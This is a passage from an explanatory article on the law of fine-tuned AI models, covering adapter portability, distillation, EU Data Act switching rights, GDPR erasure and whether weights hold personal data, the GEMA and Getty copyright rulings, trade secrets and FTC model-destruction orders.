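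The post invited OpenAI's customers to bring over their training data and fine-tune again with their existing code, but it did not offer to import a model that OpenAI had trained. So even when both companies host the same base model, the client has to take its dataset and fine-tune again. The offer for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini closed to new customers on March 31, 2026, more than a month before OpenAI announced its wind-down, so a hospital that waited for the announcement was too late to use it.

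Thinking Machines Lab may let a client download what its terms call "Available Weights". These are the weights of open models that the company lists as downloadable, and any changes the client has made to them. A hospital that fine-tuned one of these models could take a working adapter to another provider, because it can also get the base model elsewhere.

The permission has limits that a client could easily miss:

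- It covers open models that existed when the company last revised the terms, on January 10, 2026. Read literally, it doesn't cover an adapter for a model released since.
- It excludes Thinking Machines' own models unless the company agrees otherwise in writing.
- The company can remove a model or end a client's access at any time without notice.

After most terminations, the client has thirty days to download Available Weights as well as datasets, but downloading each adapter when its job finishes is safer.

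### Copying the behaviour

A client that can't get the weights can still try distillation. Before January 14, the hospital could run several thousand sets of doctors' notes through its fine-tuned GPT-4.1, save the drafts, and fine-tune an open-weight model on the pairs.

If the hospital still has its original letters, they are usually better training material, because doctors wrote them and the old model's drafts contain its mistakes. Distillation makes more sense if the hospital has lost the training file. It can also help if the model learned partly from rewards for good answers, because then no file of letters shows the behaviour the hospital wants to keep. Doctors should check the drafts before anyone trains on them, because training teaches the new model to reproduce errors such as an invented dose.

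The new model learns only what the saved drafts show. If none of them concerns a child, the new model won't learn how the old one wrote about children. The drafts may also repeat text from the original letters, so the hospital has to protect them as carefully as the letters.

Contracts can restrict distillation even when the client owns the outputs. OpenAI's business terms have long barred customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its own, with narrow exceptions. A model that drafts letters for one hospital might count as competing because it replaces a service the hospital used to buy from OpenAI, even though it can't do most of what GPT-6 does. The hospital would be wise to ask for written permission.

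Open-weight licences can contain similar terms. Meta's licence for Llama 2 banned using its outputs to improve any other language model. The licence for Llama 3.1 allows this, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama".

### What the EU Data Act requires

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives customers in the EU a legal right to switch cloud providers, wherever the provider is based. A switch works as follows, according to the Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

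1. The client gives notice. The contract can't require more than two months.
2. The provider has 30 days to complete the move and must keep the service running meanwhile. It can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and the client can also extend the period once.
3. The client then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.
4. After a successful switch, the provider must erase the client's exportable data and digital assets.

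From January 12, 2027, the provider can't charge for any of this, but the client will still have other costs. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists ordinary service fees, penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early, the new provider's charges and the engineers' time. The new provider's charges would presumably include fine-tuning a new base model.

The Act regulates switching that the customer starts. It doesn't require OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 running, or require a provider to make the hospital's next model as good as the last one. Only companies that rent out basic infrastructure, such as servers, must help a client reach equivalent results elsewhere. Other providers must offer open interfaces and export the data in a common machine-readable format.

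#### Are custom weights exportable?

The Act doesn't mention model weights. Its recitals, which explain the law and guide its interpretation, describe exportable data as at least the input and output data, including data "cogenerated" by the customer's use of the service. The uploaded letters and the model's drafts clearly qualify. The hospital can argue that the adapter also qualifies because the hospital's letters and the provider's software generated it together.

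The provider's two main replies are that exportable data excludes anything protected by its intellectual property rights or trade secrets, and that it need not hand over digital assets protected in this way. A merged model contains the whole base model, so a provider with a closed model could almost certainly withhold it on these grounds. An adapter contains no copy of the base model, but the sizes of its matrices reveal something about how the provider built it.

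The hospital could also argue that the adapter is a "digital asset", a category that includes applications and settings. Under the recitals, a customer can transfer such an asset if its right to use the asset doesn't depend on the contract it is leaving. This favours a client with an adapter for an open-weight model, because the model's licence comes from someone other than the provider. An OpenAI customer has no such right outside its contract with OpenAI.

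The Act probably helps most where moving is already technically possible. A client has a good claim to export an adapter for an open-weight model, but a weak claim to one for a closed model, which would be useless with another provider anyway. The client doesn't have to wait for a court to decide, because the Act requires the contract to list every category of data and digital asset that the client can take. If adapters aren't listed, the client can ask for them before signing.

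Services built mostly to one customer's specifications are exempt from some of the rules, including the ban on switching charges. The exemption doesn't apply to services sold at broad commercial scale from a catalogue, so it doesn't cover self-serve fine-tuning, even if the provider argues that every fine-tuned model is different.

#### Changes under negotiation

The EU has not amended the switching rules in 2026, but it may soon. *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, a July summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a draft by the Council, which represents the member states. Under the draft, most switching duties in contracts concluded by September 12, 2025 would not apply to providers that had adapted most of a standard service to one customer, or to smaller providers of anything other than basic infrastructure. The ban on switching charges would still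 apply to both groups. The draft would also state explicitly that fixed-term contracts may include proportionate penalties for leaving early.

Greenberg Traurig criticises the draft for leaving basic questions open. It is unclear which services the rules cover, particularly for companies that sell software over the internet, and whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or only demand its data. The Council settled its negotiating position on October 21, but KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament doesn't expect to adopt its own until February 2027, so the text could still change.

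In October the European Commission also published template contract clauses on switching providers. They are voluntary, so a client has to negotiate them into its contract.

### What stays behind when the files come back

Brown (2026), in *The enterprise AI legal issue you probably are not thinking about yet*, imagines a company that has used an AI system for several years. The system has sorted the company's documents, learned which sources matter and connected the terms that different departments use for the same thing. When the company leaves, the vendor returns all the original data but keeps the valuable information that the system has worked out from it.

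Brown calls this the "customer-specific knowledge layer" and doubts that existing law determines who owns it. Contracts usually divide everything into customer data and vendor technology, but this layer mixes the two. US copyright requires a human author and doesn't protect facts, however much work went into collecting them. The EU has a separate right for databases, but it doesn't clearly cover the layer either. Some of the layer may belong to nobody, in which case whoever holds the only copy has the advantage.

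An adapter is a simpler case because it is a single file that a contract can identify. Much of the layer is harder to specify. Suppose the hospital's system also searches old letters, and the provider has tuned the search based on which results doctors opened or ignored. A new provider can rebuild the search index from the letters, but it can't recover years of doctors' choices from them. Under the Data Act, a record of those choices might count as data cogenerated by the hospital's use, while the provider might call the tuned search system a trade secret.

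The hospital can reduce this problem by keeping its own copy of each draft with the doctor's corrections, which it can then use to fine-tune any later model. These copies would also reflect what its doctors have learned about good letters since the first 50,000, which an export of the original files would not include.

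## Does the law treat trained weights as containing the data?

When the hospital leaves its provider, the 50,000 letters are easy to deal with because they are files, but the adapter is harder. If the law treats the adapter's weights as containing the letters, Mrs Okafor's right to have her data erased covers them too. If it doesn't, the provider could delete the letters and lawfully keep the adapter.

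The legal test depends on the area of law. Privacy regulators consider whether someone could extract a person's data from the model, and copyright courts have considered whether the model holds a copy of a work. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy models because of how they obtained the training data, regardless of what the models contained.

### The right to erasure

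The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data erased if, for example, an organisation no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully. One exception covers records that the law requires an organisation to keep, so the hospital can usually refuse to remove a discharge letter from Mrs Okafor's medical file. But the hospital's duty to keep her file does not extend to a model trained on it.

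Under the GDPR, the hospital is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data. The provider is normally a processor, which acts on the hospital's instructions. When the service ends, a processor must delete or return all the personal data, whichever the controller chooses. If the adapter counts as personal data, the provider can't keep it.

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous information, so the dispute is about when a model is anonymous.

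### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody can read it there.

A model is anonymous only if the likelihood is "insignificant" that anyone could extract a person's data directly from the weights, or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must take into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

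The test applies to each person in the training data, so it is stricter than an average memorization rate. If a model memorized only one letter in 10,000, it would still hold five of the hospital's letters, and it would fail the test if someone could reasonably extract any of them.

Much of the opinion turns on technical evidence:

- Regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one.
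- Output filters are not enough by themselves, because regulators should also consider direct access to the weights.
- A model that withstands known attacks has shown resistance only to those attacks.
- Differential privacy counts in a model's favour. Regulators may also look at the number of weights relative to the amount of training data. The hospital's adapter, with 44 million weights for 25 million tokens, would not look reassuring.

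The organisation has to document all this. If its records don't support its claim of anonymity, a regulator can find it in breach of the GDPR's accountability rule without having to extract a letter from the model.

### The Hamburg regulator's contrary view

Five months earlier, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) had argued that language models store no personal data. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which contains information about a person. Its weights record how tokens relate to one another across all the training text. The paper contrasts this with IP addresses and exam answers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they point to particular people.

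On this view, people can demand erasure of a system's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model. An organisation may also use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully.

The argument from tokens is weak because an ordinary text file is also a string of numbers that mean nothing individually, and it still contains the letter. Hamburg answers a similar comparison, with encrypted files, by saying that no key can restore a model's complete training data. But Mrs Okafor's privacy depends on whether someone can recover her letter, not on whether they can recover all 50,000.

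Hamburg's practical argument is better. Hamburg doubts that extraction attacks count as "reasonably likely" means, because they take expertise, may be illegal and usually require the original training data to check the results. That is a fair point about a stranger attacking a model trained on the web, but it is less convincing for the hospital's model, because the hospital has the letters and a relative may know how one begins. Hamburg also accepts that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data when attacked, and it requires anyone who fine-tunes on personal data to have a legal basis and to respect people's rights over that data.

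*Language models with and without personal data*, an analysis by the law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone, so whether trained weights count as containing personal data depends on which prompts people are likely to use in a given application.

National regulators generally follow the EDPB, but a court could still agree with Hamburg.

### Comparing models with and without the record

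The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published in July 2026, make the test more concrete. Under the draft, the question is whether someone can use the data to infer something about a particular person that they couldn't have inferred from the population at large. If nobody can trace how the inference was made, one way to check is to repeat the process without that person's records and see whether the inference still works.

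Suppose the hospital's model generates the statement that Mrs Okafor probably took blood thinners after her hip operation. If a model trained without her letter generates the same statement, the first model could have learned this from other patients, so the statement doesn't show that it holds her data. An output giving her penicillin allergy does show this if only the model trained on her letter produces it. Exact unlearning and differential privacy are based on the same comparison between models trained with and without a person's data.

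The EDPB's draft also covers how sure an attacker has to be. In one example, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's staff and gets one right, but can't tell which one, so this doesn't count as identifying anybody. A model's token probabilities can therefore matter legally, because they can help an attacker tell which guesses are right. In the Enron experiment, they usually ranked correctly recovered phone numbers above wrong ones.

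Three other points in the draft affect fine-tuning contracts. A contract term that forbids users to extract data is not a legal prohibition, so it can't make a model anonymous by itself. A provider that processes letters on the hospital's behalf can't argue that it has no way of identifying the patients, because the test is whether the hospital can identify them. Data that is anonymous today can become personal again if better attacks appear, so organisations should repeat their assessment.

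The definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revising it in the Digital Omnibus, the package that would also amend the Data Act. According to the IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal*, a Council draft from February 2026 removed the new definition. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) reports that there was still no political agreement on the GDPR changes by mid-year.

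### When a filter is enough

The EDPB is more lenient about data that developers collect from the web. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another July draft, acknowledge that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model". If a developer collects sensitive data despite trying to avoid it, the draft would in some cases accept precautions such as deleting it from the dataset, testing the model against attacks and filtering its outputs. Unlearning could replace the filters if it can one day guarantee deletion.

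Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects that a filter leaves the data in the weights. The EDPB based its approach on a court ruling about search engines, but a search engine can remove a result for one person and show that it is gone. The commentary concludes that the draft in effect requires "a defensible record of diligence" rather than a measurable reduction in harm.

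The hospital could not rely on this leniency because it chose to train on health records. The draft covers data scraped from outside sources, and its exception applies only to sensitive data collected unintentionally. The hospital can also afford to retrain with a letter left out of the data, unlike the developer of a model trained on the whole web. Under Opinion 28/2024, regulators should weigh cost and technical feasibility when they choose a remedy, and the opinion gives retraining as an example of what a company could do.

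### California's answer

California settled part of the question by statute. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 1, 2025, amended the state's main consumer privacy law to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". Its examples include AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". Shortly before the governor signed the bill, Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) reported that Hamburg's paper might lead American and European regulators to diverge. California and the EDPB then both took a broader view than Hamburg.

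The amendment doesn't say how a business should delete information from a model. Because it refers to systems and their outputs, a company could argue that a reliable filter makes its system no longer "capable" of revealing the data. A consumer could reply that anyone who removes the filter can still get the data. The statute largely excludes medical information that other health privacy laws cover, so it would do little for Mrs Okafor. It is more useful to someone like a shop's customer whose messages were used to fine-tune a chatbot.

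### Two copyright rulings in one week

Courts have considered this question sooner under copyright law. In November 2025, judges in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights can be a copy of the works used to train it.

#### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple prompts. Munich's Regional Court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes evidence that the models gave the memorised tokens probabilities "often close to 100%".

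EU copyright law gives authors control over copies made "by any means and in any form". In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held that both the lyrics memorized in the model and the lyrics in its replies were such copies. OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied this exception to building a training dataset but not to training the model.

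The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also ordered OpenAI to disclose information, and left the amount of damages to be decided later. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the judges accepted that text is hard to remove from a trained model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement.

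Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the court's reasoning stretches the idea of reproduction too far by counting text that a model memorized incidentally. OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court.

#### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. During the case Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs. That left the claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

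Under UK law, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court accepted that a model could be an "article" even though it isn't a physical object. But it found on the evidence that the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*), so Getty lost this part of the case.

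#### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the evidence. GEMA could show specific lyrics in a model's output, whereas the London court found no stored photographs. It mattered to both courts whether the weights held the works. An English court might decide differently from the judge in *Getty* if it saw a model reproduce a whole song.

The appeal in London could make that evidence less important. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy, as Tobitt (2025) reports. If so, a model may count as an infringing copy if making it involved unlawful copying. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 and wrote that the argument had "a real prospect of success", according to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* also lists the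 appeal as pending.

For a fine-tuning client, copyright is useful mainly for long, original texts such as a manufacturer's repair manuals. It protects wording, not facts, so it can't cover the fact that Mrs Okafor is allergic to penicillin. The client also gave the provider permission to train on its texts, but a claim like GEMA's becomes relevant if that permission ends while the provider keeps the model, or if the manuals turn up in a model that other customers use.

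### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law can protect a manufacturer's method of predicting failures even if the model never reproduces a document. In the EU and the US, the firm has to show three things about the information:

- people in the field don't generally know it and can't easily find it out;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- the firm took reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The firm must then prove that someone obtained, used or disclosed the secret without permission. It needs to identify the method precisely, for example as a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history. Showing that a competitor's model has become better at predicting failures is not enough, because the competitor may have worked out the method independently or learned it from other customers' data.

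A planted code that turns up in the model would suggest that the model was trained on the firm's records. The firm could also compare the model with one trained without those records. If only the first uses the unusual combination, the records are the likely source. If the model is a provider's general model, the firm would probably need a court order to see the training logs.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive lets courts order the destruction of electronic files "containing or embodying" a secret. "Embodying" fits weights, because a model can apply a method without containing a description of it. A court would still have to consider whether destroying the model was proportionate, especially if the model had many other uses.

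#### Can a model give the secret away?

A trade secret loses its legal protection when it becomes generally known, and releasing a model can cause this. A method stays secret if a few engineers learn it from a private model under a duty of confidentiality. But if the firm publishes the weights or opens the model to everyone, a competitor may be able to work out the method by testing the model. EU and US law generally allow people to study a product they obtained lawfully, unless a contract validly forbids it.

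A competitor may still misappropriate a trade secret by copying publicly available information on a large scale. *Compulife v Newman* (2020), a US appeals court case, concerned a database of life-insurance quotes that anyone could look up individually on a public website. The defendants had used software to copy millions of them. The court held that this could be misappropriation even though no single quote was secret. A firm could make the same argument against a competitor that sent its model hundreds of thousands of prompts to copy what it had learned. The argument would be stronger if the firm had limited each user's queries and banned such copying in its terms.

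The law requires a firm to take reasonable precautions here, but not to prove that nobody could extract the secret. Uploading records under a contract that requires confidentiality and forbids other training is probably reasonable, while pasting them into a chatbot that learns from its users' inputs probably isn't. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Checklist for the use of LLM-based chatbots* (2023) warned that such shared services put business secrets at risk. If a secret becomes public despite the firm's precautions, the firm can't make it secret again and can only seek compensation from whoever disclosed it unlawfully.

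### Orders to destroy models

In several settlements, the FTC, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to destroy models developed with data they had obtained or kept improperly. It has done so without addressing what the weights contain.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo-storage company (2021) | It misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, facial data from users who had not consented, and any facial-recognition models developed with users' photos |
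| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | Their weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data, and any models or algorithms developed with it |

Orders like these depend only on whether the company used the data to develop the model, so nobody has to extract a photo or run a membership test. This makes the remedy far easier to apply than a right that depends on what the weights contain, provided that the company's training records are complete and accurate.

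The remedy would suit a fine-tuning dispute, because a provider that secretly trained a second adapter on the hospital's letters could destroy that adapter and leave the base model alone. In January 2024 FTC staff cited the earlier orders when they warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their promises about customers' data. But the hospital can't enforce the FTC's rules itself, so it would have to persuade the agency to act or sue for breach of contract.

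Neither Everalbum nor WW involved a large language model, and destroying one because of a small part of its training data would be a much more drastic step. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 and asked for the destruction of GPT models that incorporate its articles. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy the pirated files, but not its models.

European regulators can also order a model destroyed. Opinion 28/2024 mentions erasing the unlawfully used part of a dataset and, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The regulator must consider whether the order is proportionate, which includes considering the harm to the people concerned and whether retraining would solve the problem. A fine-tuned adapter is therefore a more likely target than its base model, because the provider can replace the adapter for the price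 of another training job.
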